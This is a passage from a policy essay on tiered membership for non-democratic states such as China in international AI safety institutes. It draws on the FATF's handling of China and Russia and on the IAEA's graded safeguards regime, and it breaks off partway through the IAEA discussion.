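# Graduated participation for non-democratic states in AI safety institutions

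## What a participation ladder is and why one is proposed for AI safety

A participation ladder is a set of ordered statuses in an international institution, each with more rights and duties than the one below. A state might enter as an observer, which attends meetings but has no vote, and later become an associate or a full member. Some states keep a lower status permanently. Older institutions have dealt with China, Russia and other non-democratic states in this way. China, for example, was an observer at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, before it became a member, and it is still an observer at the Arctic Council. Since 2024, researchers have proposed something similar for AI safety institutes, the government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks.

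### China inside, China outside

China builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. One Chinese model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called it the world's largest open-source model by that count. Yet China is not a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), the main forum where governments compare methods for testing such systems. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union, according to the British institute, UK AISI (2026).

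Giving China a full seat would have drawbacks. Full members see what the others share, and some of that information is risky to give to a rival. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, give two examples: the architecture of a system under test, and techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Either could help the recipient build stronger AI. Test results can also be sensitive, such as those showing how much a model helps with cyberattacks. And companies let institutes test their models voluntarily, so they may grant less access once they know the results will be shared.

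The politics are also difficult. The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing replies that Washington wants to monopolize the industry, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Not every member treats the Network as neutral. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

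Leaving China out also has drawbacks. Chinese developers have no say in what the members agree about testing models or holding them back, and no obligation to follow it. Outsiders can download and test an open model such as Kimi K3, but only after its release, when nobody can recall it. These tests reveal little about what the developer checked beforehand or what else it has not released. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wants the United States to slow China's progress and keep the most advanced chips from it. But he wrote in September 2026, as ABC News reported, that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

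Partial participation is possible because what institutes share varies widely in sensitivity. Adan and colleagues rate several kinds of information as very low risk: how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing and for what, the software that runs the tests, and the definition of an AI incident. A Chinese institute could have all of this without access to the internals of anyone's model. They therefore suggest that China, or particular Chinese institutions, might join on a lower rung of the ladder.

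### Observer, associate, member

Institutions use terms like "observer" and "associate" loosely, and an observer in one body may have more say than an associate in another. Comparing participants' obligations and their rights to attend, speak, see documents and vote is more reliable than comparing their titles.

| Status | Attend | Speak | See documents | Vote | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
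| Observer | Yes, often only some meetings | Usually | A selection | No | Light: expert input, respect for the rules of the meeting |
| Associate | Yes, in the committees or projects it has joined | Yes | Those of its committees or projects | Not on the institution's general decisions | Contribute work and information; keep the rules of what it has joined |
| Member | Yes | Yes | All that members share | Yes | Keep all the rules, help to run and pay for the institution, accept whatever review it requires |

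Adan and colleagues' scheme for the Network follows this pattern closely. Core members vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. In return, they help run it and maintain strong cybersecurity. Associates join working groups, to which they must make real contributions. They see some of the shared material and sit in on decisions without voting. Observers take part in particular projects and give expert advice. They can be governments, companies, universities or individuals.

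Associate status is meant primarily for countries whose work on AI safety is still young, but Adan and colleagues would also use it for a country that already does substantial safety work but that the core members are reluctant to work with closely. A country new to the field moves up by building technical skill, whereas China already tests models and would move up only by persuading the other members that it is reliable, which technical training would not achieve.

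The four rights also need not expand together, and their value depends on the institution. Members guard the vote where a body makes binding rules or can act only by consensus. The Network had no formal procedure for making decisions when Adan and colleagues wrote, so a vote in it had little value and access to its documents mattered far more. A ladder copied from a treaty organisation, with the vote on the top rung, would therefore restrict the wrong right most tightly.

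### Who counts as non-democratic, and who decides

A non-democratic state, for present purposes, is one whose rulers do not face free and competitive elections. Several indices classify states on this point. A prominent one comes from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use its data to sort countries into four types:

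- A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basic freedoms of expression and association.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but those freedoms, and the fairness of the vote, fall short.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, with satisfactory freedoms around them.
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

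For 2025 they class China as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral autocracy.

Both of those classifications are clear, but others are less certain. Of the 179 countries in the report, 21 are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could change their classification. By this measure, not all of the Network's members are democracies. Singapore is an electoral autocracy, Kenya is one of the 21 uncertain cases, and the United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy in 2025. Anyone who wants to exclude China from the Network because of its regime type has to explain why Singapore can be a member.

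Regime type matters for AI safety, mostly because it affects what outsiders can see. Where the press, the courts and the opposition are free, people inside the country will often expose a government's broken promises. In a closed autocracy, outsiders have far fewer such sources, so they must rely on their own checks or on signals that the government would find hard to fake. This argument is about the available evidence and doesn't require judging China's constitution.

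China's government objects to the grading. In a white paper called *China: Democracy That Works*, China's State Council Information Office (2021) argued that democracy has no fixed model, that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, and that assessing every political system "against a single yardstick" is itself undemocratic. The office still proposed its own tests for evaluating political systems, including whether changes of leadership are orderly and lawful and whether power is under effective restraint, and it found that China's system works. It objected to outside judges, whom it called "self-appointed".

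China has taken the same position in its AI diplomacy. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their "social system", and opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back. In September 2025 the ministry put sovereign equality first among its principles for AI governance, with every country taking part "on an equal footing". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, report a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping urged states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In the same passage, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, an aim most Network members would share.

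Read literally, "an equal footing" rules out the lower steps of any ladder, but China evidently does not always insist on it, since it has accepted observer status in more than one institution. China is probably least willing to accept a lower status when that status amounts to a verdict on its political system. A values test, meaning an entry requirement about a state's political system or its commitment to rights, is such a verdict. A requirement to publish test results or admit inspectors need not be one, provided that every applicant faces it.

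### Three ways a ladder could change behaviour

The literature on international institutions offers three mechanisms through which participation could have further effects if China took a lower step on the ladder. These mechanisms do not all support the same policy.

The most familiar is conditionality, in which the institution grants a higher status only after the state makes certain changes. Adan and colleagues suggest a small version for AI companies, which would have to honour the voluntary safety commitments they made at the White House and at the 2024 Seoul AI summit before they could observe the Network's work. For conditionality to work, the applicant must want the status and believe that the institution will withhold it until the change comes and grant it afterwards. Conditionality fails when members admit a state early for political reasons, or when the applicant has a good outside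 option, meaning what it can get elsewhere if it refuses the terms.

A requirement can also be used for screening. The institution sets a burdensome task and observes which states complete it. Members learn which states already intended to cooperate and can share more with them. This is useful even if the requirement makes no applicant more cooperative.

Through socialisation, officials who meet the same foreign counterparts year after year may come to see certain practices as normal, such as writing up an accident or letting a foreigner read a test protocol. This requires no bargain, but the same people must keep coming and have influence at home. When Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, China sent a delegation of academics under a vice minister of science and technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).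 Individual Chinese experts also joined some of the Network's first meetings in San Francisco a year later. Whether contact with scholars changes what a ministry or company does depends on connections inside China that outsiders can't see well. Repeated contact can also influence the hosts, who may get used to a guest who reveals nothing.

These mechanisms imply different times for admitting a state. If membership works mainly through conditionality or screening, members should wait until the applicant has met demanding requirements. If it works mainly through socialisation, they should admit the state early, since every year outside is a year without contact. A ladder offers a way to do both, with a lower step that provides contact for little commitment and an upper step that carries the stricter conditions. The difficulty is deciding how much the lower step should offer. If it gives a state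 most of what it wanted, the state has little reason to climb, and if it gives nothing, its officials will stop taking part.

### The screening condition

Scholars have used the idea that entry requirements can sort states to study alliances. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjectured that institutions tighten their membership conditions when they are unsure what other states want. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applied this to the enlargement of NATO, where Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had to meet a set of standards before they joined. Only states more committed to cooperation will meet such standards if they are demanding. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, supplies a reason to set the requirements before entry, because an institution can only mildly punish members who break their commitments and so has little influence over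 states that have already joined.

The logic fits in one line. Let C be the cost of meeting a requirement, and let G be what a state gains from the status it would then receive. A sincere cooperator intends to keep the rules. An insincere one wants the benefits and intends to break the rules when that pays. Each applies if its gain exceeds the cost, so the requirement separates them only if

G(insincere) < C < G(sincere)

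Suppose, for illustration, that the status is worth 10 to a sincere state and 4 to an insincere one. If the requirement is a burden of only 2 on the same scale, such as signing a declaration, both states will sign and the members will learn nothing about which is sincere. If the burden is 12, neither will apply. If it is 7, only the sincere state will. Members who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely would still be at 50% after a state accepted a burden of 2, but would be certain of its sincerity after it accepted a burden of 7. In practice, some insincere states will get through. If one in five would accept the burden of 7 because it values the status unusually highly, the members should end up about 83% confident that a state that accepts it is sincere (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)).

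Several things can close the window between 4 and 10. The first, and the most serious for AI, is a benefit worth more to the insincere state than to the sincere one. Suppose the new status comes with elicitation techniques that a rival could use to build stronger models. The insincere state's gain might then rise from 4 to 11, above the sincere state's 10. Any requirement strict enough to deter the insincere state would then deter the sincere one too, so the remedy is to remove the techniques from the package rather than make the requirement stricter.

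Outside options also matter, because a state compares joining with its next best alternative. If a sincere state could get 5 from another institution and an insincere one could get 3, their net gains from joining fall to 5 and 1. The requirement that imposed a burden of 7 and worked well before would now deter both, so the members would have to lower it to somewhere between 1 and 5.

So far the requirement has been equally burdensome for both kinds of state, but the best requirements are harder on insincere states. An inspection might impose a burden of 3 on an honest laboratory, in staff time and some loss of secrecy, and 9 on a laboratory with something to hide. Such a requirement separates the two kinds of state if the burden is smaller than the gain for a sincere state and larger than the gain for an insincere one. This can hold even if both value the status equally. If both value it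 at 8, the sincere state accepts the inspection and the insincere state refuses. A values test can fail to separate them because it is too burdensome for both. If the Chinese government would find it unbearable to submit to one, at a burden of 50 whatever its intentions about AI, then China stays out either way, and the members learn nothing about how it would behave.

The model simplifies a great deal. A government is made up of many agencies with different aims, and "sincere" describes its intentions only when it joins. Leaders change, and a state that meant well then may not ten years later.

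### Changed practice, trust and the selection problem

Two outcomes are worth looking for after a state has spent some years on a ladder. The first is changed practice, meaning laws, inspections or conduct that outsiders can check. Examples include a statute that makes developers report accidents or a completed visit by foreign experts, but not a minister's speech in favour of safety.

The second is trust, meaning here only a willingness to share more with a state or to verify it less. Members show trust when they share a class of documents they used to withhold, or accept a state's own results for tests they once insisted on repeating. Friendly communiqués are not evidence of trust, and less verification may not be either, because inspectors also make fewer visits when their budget shrinks or the state stops letting them in.

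A state's practice and other members' trust in it can change independently. Conditionality may change a state's practice while members keep checking every detail because they know the state acted for a reward. Screening can raise trust in a state whose practice has not changed, and that trust is well placed if the state was sincere. Trust without good practice is the dangerous combination, and a comfortable lower step on the ladder might well produce it, because members can mistake familiarity for evidence.

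Even where states do change their practice, it is hard to know whether the ladder contributed, because the states that climb may be those that would have changed anyway. This is known as the selection problem. Suppose ten states are outside an institution, and six of them will pass a law on AI accidents whatever happens. Those six can easily meet the entry requirement, so they join, while the other four stay out. Five years later, every state that joined has the law and none of the others do, so the institution looks effective even though it had no effect.

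China offers an example of how such a mistake could arise. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, while China was outside the Network. Had China become an observer in 2025, many people would now credit the Network with the benchmark.

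The better an entry requirement screens out states that do not intend to cooperate, the less members' good conduct shows about whether membership changes how states behave. Cross-national studies try to correct for this statistically, but a single case calls for more specific evidence. A law that copies an institution's wording on a point no domestic lobby cared about is hard to explain without the institution's influence. So is a reform that a government resisted for years and then passed once members made it a condition of the next step. Cases where states met the conditions but were not admitted also help, because they show how states behave without the reward of membership. Timing alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that changes its law in the year before admission may be responding to the offer, or may have applied because the law was already on its way.

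## The FATF: China's path from observer to evaluated member

The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 Recommendations cover, among other things, which acts a country should make crimes, what banks must find out about their customers, and how quickly a government must freeze a terrorist's money. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and the FATF cannot fine anyone. It relies on peer review, which it calls mutual evaluation. Experts from other states visit a country and grade its laws and its results, and the FATF publishes the grades.

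*International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, describes two public lists on which the FATF can place countries with bad enough grades. North Korea is on the black list. The FATF wants all countries to close the branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships with them, through which banks in different countries move money for each other. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix specified faults by a deadline. The FATF does not demand extra checks on customers from these countries, but it encourages members to consider its findings when they assess risk.

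The FATF has published grades for China since 2007. They show which laws changed, roughly when, and which gaps stayed open for years, so they address the selection problem better than a before-and-after comparison does.

### How a country gets in

The FATF's current admission procedure has this order:

1. A minister commits the country in writing to support the Recommendations, to undergo a mutual evaluation and the follow-up to it, and to take an active part in the FATF's work.
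2. The FATF's president visits with heads of delegations and members of the steering group. They check the commitment with ministers, members of parliament and officials. They also judge whether the country could pass an evaluation and reach satisfactory legal compliance within three years, especially on five basics: the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, checks on customers, record keeping, and reports of suspicious transactions.
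3. If the visit goes well, the plenary (the meeting of all members, which takes the decisions) may invite the country to attend as an observer.
4. Experts carry out the mutual evaluation.
5. If the result is good enough, the plenary admits the country as a member.
6. The new member reports back on the faults the experts found, until the plenary is satisfied.

If the plenary decides after the visit not to invite the country yet, it may appoint a contact group. The group works with the country's officials and reports to every plenary on when an invitation would be sensible.

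Members therefore admit a candidate as an observer based on a promise and a forecast, and they evaluate it before giving it a say in decisions. The written procedure refers to standards from 2012, so China joined under an earlier version, but the steps came in the same order.

Most countries never begin this procedure but still have most of the duties. They belong to one of the FATF's regional bodies, which apply the same Recommendations and run the same kind of peer review. Together with the FATF's own members, these countries form its Global Network of more than 200 jurisdictions. The regional bodies are the FATF's associate members, so a country such as Kenya traditionally attended FATF meetings only as part of its region's delegation. This restriction has loosened a little, with Kenya attending as a guest, and Nigeria and Jamaica doing so from October 2025 (FATF, 2025). In June 2026 the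 FATF (2026) welcomed the continued presence of Jamaica and Nigeria "under their own flags" and launched a consultative group for the chairs of the regional bodies.

| Status | Example | What it brings | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member of a regional body only | Namibia | A full part in the regional body; FATF meetings through its delegation | The Recommendations and peer review |
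| Guest | Nigeria, Jamaica | Attendance at FATF meetings in the country's own name | The same |
| Observer country | China, 2005–2007 | Attendance while the country prepares for membership | A ministerial commitment and an evaluation on a timetable |
| Member | China since June 2007 | A part in decisions on standards, lists and other members' evaluations | Peer review, follow-up, financial contributions |
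| Suspended member | Russia since February 2023 | Regional rights only | The Recommendations and financial contributions |

The FATF also grants observer status to organisations that will never become members. The latest is a network of central banks and regulators from developing economies, which became an observer in June 2026. Countries with observer status, however, have usually been candidates for membership.

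### China joins with half its grades below standard

China started at the regional level, founding the Eurasian Group (EAG) in Moscow in October 2004 with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Four months later it attended its first FATF plenary as an observer. The FATF (2005) reported that, in return for observer status, the Chinese authorities had promised to implement the Recommendations, undergo a mutual evaluation, and play an active part regionally and worldwide. China would be eligible for membership after "a successful mutual evaluation".

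In 2006 China's legislature widened the offence of money laundering in the criminal code and then, in October, passed the country's first anti-money-laundering law, which took effect in January 2007. In June 2007 the FATF plenary adopted the evaluation of China, and China became a full member.

China's grades were poor, with 25 of the 49 recommendations then in force rated partially compliant or non-compliant, the bottom two of four grades. The other two were compliant and largely compliant. Forty of the recommendations were general and nine covered terrorist financing. Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007) compared China's eight fully compliant grades with the United Kingdom's 24 in roughly the same period. FATF's own summary, *Mutual Evaluation of China*, praised "significant progress" in "a very short time",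 but also noted an apparent reluctance to prosecute money laundering in its own right rather than as an add-on to another known crime.

It is hard to call that evaluation a success in the ordinary sense. China received some of its weak grades on the Core and Key Recommendations, which the FATF considered most important. The members seem to have admitted China because it was making progress. They also had their own reason to admit it, since a system for tracing dirty money is of little use if it leaves out China's banks.

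The prospect of FATF membership probably affected the speed and content of China's anti-money-laundering law more than the decision to write one. China passed the law after becoming an observer and before its evaluation, which is consistent with an effort to qualify for membership. But Chinese legislators had begun drafting it in 2004, before the FATF admitted China as an observer.

The entry requirement was a poor test of sincerity. It required a statute and an inspection, and a government that wanted its banks to expand abroad would have accepted both whether or not it meant to enforce the statute. The members learned more from the evaluation itself, which showed where China's system was weak.

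### Eight follow-up reports

After admitting China, the FATF placed it under enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring, because of its low grades on Core and Key Recommendations. China reported on its progress to the plenary, and the eighth follow-up report, the FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*, went before the members in February 2012. The report states that China had raised 16 of the 25 weak recommendations to an adequate level, but it lists only 15. This discrepancy does not change the overall picture much.

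One reform from this period closely matches the FATF's demands. The evaluators had found that China lacked a proper legal basis for freezing terrorists' assets. In October 2011, in the same week as a FATF plenary, the standing committee of China's legislature passed a decision on counter-terrorism that defined terrorist activity, provided for official lists of terrorists, and required financial institutions to freeze the assets of anyone listed.

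The timing suggests FATF influence but does not prove it, because deadly attacks that July in Hotan and Kashgar, in the western region of Xinjiang, had given the government its own reason to legislate. The content of the legislation is better evidence. Rules on bank accounts are not an obvious response to street violence, and the FATF had been asking for exactly those rules.

The FATF reported progress but cautioned that the follow-up was a review on paper, less thorough than a mutual evaluation. It covered only the recommendations with low grades and relied mainly on laws and on data that China supplied, which no visiting team had verified. The review could therefore establish that a rule existed, but it provided much less evidence of whether banks followed it.

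### Better laws and uncertain results

The FATF merged its recommendations into 40 in 2012. By the time of China's next evaluation, evaluators had also begun giving each country two sets of grades, one for technical compliance and one for effectiveness. Technical compliance covers a country's laws and powers, while effectiveness covers whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money.

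Staff of the International Monetary Fund led the evaluation, which the FATF published in April 2019. The FATF's summary, *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), credited China with a strong understanding of the risks it faced. The evaluators gave China the second-highest grade for effectiveness on three of the 11 outcomes and the top grade on none. They gave it one of the bottom two grades for technical compliance on 18 of the 40 recommendations, and China returned to enhanced follow-up.

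The technical grades then rose quickly. According to GRC World Forums, the first follow-up brought three upgrades but left the financial intelligence unit, the office that analyses suspicious transactions, with a low grade because China had split its functions within the central bank. In October 2021 FATF raised six more grades, including the unit's, according to its *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021). Two more upgrades followed in November 2022, according to FATF's 2022 report of the same title.

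| Year | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 (49 recommendations) | 8 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| 2019 (40 recommendations) | 7 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 7 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 2021 | 9 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| 2022 | 9 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

The 2007 row uses an older standard, so only the later rows, which describe laws and powers, are directly comparable. China went from 22 good technical grades to 31 in under four years, and no one outside the country regraded its results in that time. *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (FATF, 2021), the full 2021 report, is subtitled "Technical Compliance Re-Rating" and does not reassess effectiveness.

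One of the upgrades is fairly strong evidence of outside influence. Chinese law long held, as a matter of principle, that criminals who laundered their own proceeds were guilty only of the original crime. Outside evaluators criticised this in 2007 and again in 2019. China kept the rule until March 2021, when an amendment making self-laundering a crime took effect, and that October the FATF raised China's grade for the offence. Domestic campaigns against corruption and telephone fraud may also have contributed to the change, because it gave prosecutors in those cases a new charge.

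Prosecutors did use it, charging 707 people with money laundering in 2020, more than four times the number in 2019, and 2,971 in 2023. This change in practice is directly relevant to the reluctance that the evaluators noticed in 2007. The counts don't measure how much money the courts recovered or how large the cases were.

Other gaps lasted longer, and at the end of 2022 China was still non-compliant on four recommendations. Three concern businesses and professions outside finance, such as estate agents, lawyers and dealers in precious metals, and the fourth concerns who really controls trusts and similar arrangements. The 2006 law had left the duties of non-financial businesses to later regulations. The revised law, which lists the main duties in the statute itself, took effect only in January 2025, after eighteen years of membership and monitoring. Peer review kept this gap public but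 could not make the government close it.

### The evaluation now under way

According to the FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar*, the FATF is conducting China's fifth-round evaluation jointly with its Asia-Pacific body and the EAG. The evaluation runs from November 2025 to the plenary discussion in February 2027, and the visit may start in June 2026. Because the evaluation is unfinished, China's latest effectiveness grades still date from 2019.

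China is preparing extensively for the evaluation. The central bank made it a key task for 2026, China Daily reported. Caixin Global's *China issues new asset freezing rules under anti money laundering law* (2026) describes rules that the bank and seven other agencies issued in January 2026, which require institutions to freeze the assets of terrorists and sanctioned entities immediately. China's grades on asset freezing had remained low after 2022. In November a central bank official said that preparations had entered the sprint stage, according to 齐 (2026) in *央行反洗钱局：推动反洗钱落地见效，聚焦风险突出重点领域*, published by the business outlet Yicai.

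Enforcement has become more visible too. 京报网's *剑指反洗钱！央行六周连开66张罚单* (2026), a report on the Beijing Daily's website, counted 66 central bank penalties in six weeks. One batch, totaling about 9.9 million yuan, went to seven banks, including four of the largest state-owned ones, and 19 of their staff. That is very little money for banks of that size. The penalties may be a temporary effort to impress the FATF's assessors. One way to check is to see whether they continue at a similar rate after February 2027.

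The other FATF members were comfortable with China in a leading role. They accepted a Chinese central bank official, Xiangmin Liu, as president for a year from July 2019, only months after adopting a critical report on his country. But they did not verify China's compliance any less. China was still in enhanced follow-up in 2022 and is now going through another full evaluation. This does not mean they distrust China in particular, since no member can earn an exemption from evaluation, and the United States is scheduled for the same round.

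### Membership or the banks?

China's banks wanted to operate abroad, which gave China a strong reason to comply that had little to do with a seat in the plenary. When a foreign bank applies to open a branch in the United States, the law lets the Federal Reserve consider whether the bank's home country is developing rules against money laundering or taking part in international efforts against it. In November 2007, five months after China joined the FATF, the Federal Reserve approved a New York branch for China Merchants Bank. Because membership helped with market access, the two motives are hard to separate.

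The threat to access did not end with admission. In February 2019 Caixin Global's *China Needs to Do Better Collecting Data on Money Laundering, Agency Says* (2019) cited a source on the possible consequences for countries that fall short, which included restrictions on the overseas accounts and businesses of their people and companies. China was closer to that danger than the headlines suggested. Under the rules of that round, any of several results could send a country to the review that precedes grey-listing:

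- low technical grades on 20 or more recommendations, where China had 18;
- low technical grades on three of six especially important recommendations, where China had two;
- one of the two lower effectiveness grades on nine outcomes, at least two of them in the lowest grade, where China had eight outcomes in the lower grades.

China stayed just within each of these limits. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the grades to spare it, though the narrow margins make the suspicion understandable. Chinese officials knew how little room they had, which may explain why China moved so quickly over the next three years.

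Pressure on banking access can evidently get laws passed without any promise of a higher status, as the experience of countries outside the FATF shows. In the same 2005 announcement that welcomed China as an observer, the FATF removed the Cook Islands, Indonesia and the Philippines from its list of non-cooperative countries, the forerunner of today's lists. All three had introduced customer identification and suspicious transaction reporting, and had set up financial intelligence units. None was a member or had observer status like China's. Algeria and Namibia also completed their action plans and left the grey list in June 2026 without being members.

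Membership itself probably had a narrower effect on China. Candidacy set a deadline for having a law in place. For years afterward, the follow-up process required Chinese officials to explain specific failings to their foreign counterparts. An outside deadline may also help China's central bank win cooperation from domestic agencies it does not control. These effects are real, but market access looks like the larger force, and the long list of technical upgrades would be surprising without it.

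This limits how far the FATF can serve as a model for AI. The Network has no equivalent of correspondent banking, and an AI developer does not lose access to foreign markets because its country did badly in a peer review. Graduated membership modelled on the FATF's steps would therefore reproduce only the weaker of the two influences that moved China.

### When governments use the standards against critics

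The Recommendations ask governments to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorist financiers. Civil society groups have long accused authoritarian governments of using this as a pretext for repression. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of dozens of journalists and organisations, many of them critical of the government. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction, an area where its FATF evaluation had found faults. The law also allowed the interior minister to suspend association board members charged with terrorism offences, and such charges are common against government critics in Turkey.

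China needed no such pretext to control non-profits, and had put foreign ones under police supervision by 2017. The 2011 counter-terrorism decision is more awkward for the FATF, which had pressed for a way to freeze terrorists' assets. The Chinese government supplied one that rested on its own broad definition of terrorism. Human rights groups have long objected that China's definitions can cover peaceful Uyghur activism. In 2021 the FATF raised China's grade on non-profits to largely compliant, but that grade measures protection against terrorist financing, not freedom of association.

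The FATF has acknowledged the problem. In 2021 it began studying the unintended consequences of its standards. When it put Turkey on the grey list that October, it urged the government not to disrupt or discourage legitimate non-profit work. In 2023 it rewrote the recommendation on non-profits to require measures that are focused and proportionate to the risk, and evaluators can now mark a country down for excessive measures. In June 2026 it changed the recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that the sanctions do not block money and goods for humanitarian aid.

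These changes help by depriving governments of an excuse, but they help less when an organisation's account is already frozen. A lower grade comes years later, and the FATF's lists target countries that do too little against illicit finance, so a government that does too much has less reason to fear them.

### Russia's suspension

Russia's history in the FATF shows that a state can also lose standing. Russia was on the FATF's list of non-cooperative countries in 2000 and became a member in 2003. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members withdrew its rights in stages. In June 2022, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*, they barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles, from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership, and from supplying experts for peer reviews. They added further restrictions in October and suspended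 its membership on 24 February 2023.

Russia lost its FATF membership rights but must still implement the standards and pay its contributions, according to the terms quoted in Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*. It also remains an active member of the EAG, with full rights there. By contrast, Russia left the Council of Europe entirely in 2022. Russian officials have made use of their remaining status. When the FATF left the suspension in place in June 2024, Russia's financial monitoring agency pointed to its presidency of the EAG, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024).

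The FATF suspended Russia on broadly political grounds, not for failing an evaluation. Members held that the war violated the principles of cooperation and mutual respect on which they had agreed to apply the standards. In February 2025, FATF president Elisa de Anda told AML Intelligence (2025) that the suspension was "unprecedented" and different from any listing. The Russian government uses the same distinction for its own ends. The state news agency TASS wrote in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* that the FATF had found no objective reasons to blacklist a country in full compliance, although the FATF had not found Russia fully compliant.

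Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, which would do far more damage to Russia's banks. In October 2024 China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the proposal, AML Intelligence reported, citing Reuters. Designers of a participation ladder should consider this drawback of full membership, because once China had a say in decisions, it could use it to shield a partner. But regime type does not explain the coalition, since South Africa is a democracy. Some members may have wanted to reserve the black list for failures of financial regulation.

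The suspension has not changed Russia's conduct in Ukraine, and probably no one expected it to. It has kept Russia out of decisions about other countries while leaving it answerable for its own banks, which would have been harder after expulsion. In June 2026 the FATF stated that the suspension "continues to stand", and the October plenary again added no country to the black list.

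## The IAEA: one membership, several levels of inspection

All members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have the same formal status, but they differ in how much they must show inspectors. This is nearly the reverse of the FATF, which holds every country to the same standards but gives countries different roles in the organization.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it for weapons. Almost any state can join. The agency's Board of Governors recommends an applicant, and the General Conference, in which every member has one vote, approves it. Both bodies are supposed to consider whether the applicant will respect the UN Charter, but they don't grade its political system. The agency had 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. China, Russia and Iran are all members. A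 state can also accept inspections without joining. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had inspection agreements in force in June 2025, more than the agency has members.

Seats on the 35-member Board are scarcer. The Board judges whether states have kept their agreements and can report those that haven't to the UN Security Council. Each year the outgoing Board designates members, usually 13, that are the most advanced in nuclear technology either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a quota for each region. A technically advanced state can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely, whatever inspections it accepts at home. An AI institution with the same rule would have to give China a seat immediately.

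### What inspectors may see

The IAEA calls its inspections, and the accounting behind them, "safeguards". The oldest safeguards agreements cover single facilities. Typically a supplier sold a reactor on condition that the buyer let the IAEA monitor it. Inspectors may check that reactor, its fuel and the material it produces, but have no right to enter the building next door. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type. None of them has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and allows only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to have nuclear weapons. In 2022 the agreements covered one research reactor in Israel, and seven power reactors and two research reactors in Pakistan, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). India's agreement is wider,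 covering all the facilities that India classes as civilian.

All other NPT members must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The government declares its material and the design of each facility, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors weigh, count and sample the material to check that it matches the accounts, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. The guideline for highly enriched uranium is once a month, according to Liechtenstein's 2026 Associated Press report, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

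The weakness of comprehensive agreements is that inspectors mostly visit sites the government has declared. They can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but a government with something to hide will refuse. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed their checks.

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. Other countries complained that this was unfair, and all five eventually made voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. Under these agreements, the state lists some facilities, the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect, and the state may later withdraw material. The IAEA chooses very few, and for 2024 it reached conclusions about ten facilities across all five countries, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. Inspectors' time is limited, and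 a country that already has a legal arsenal has little reason to divert fuel from its power stations to weapons. The IAEA (2024) can conclude only that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows.

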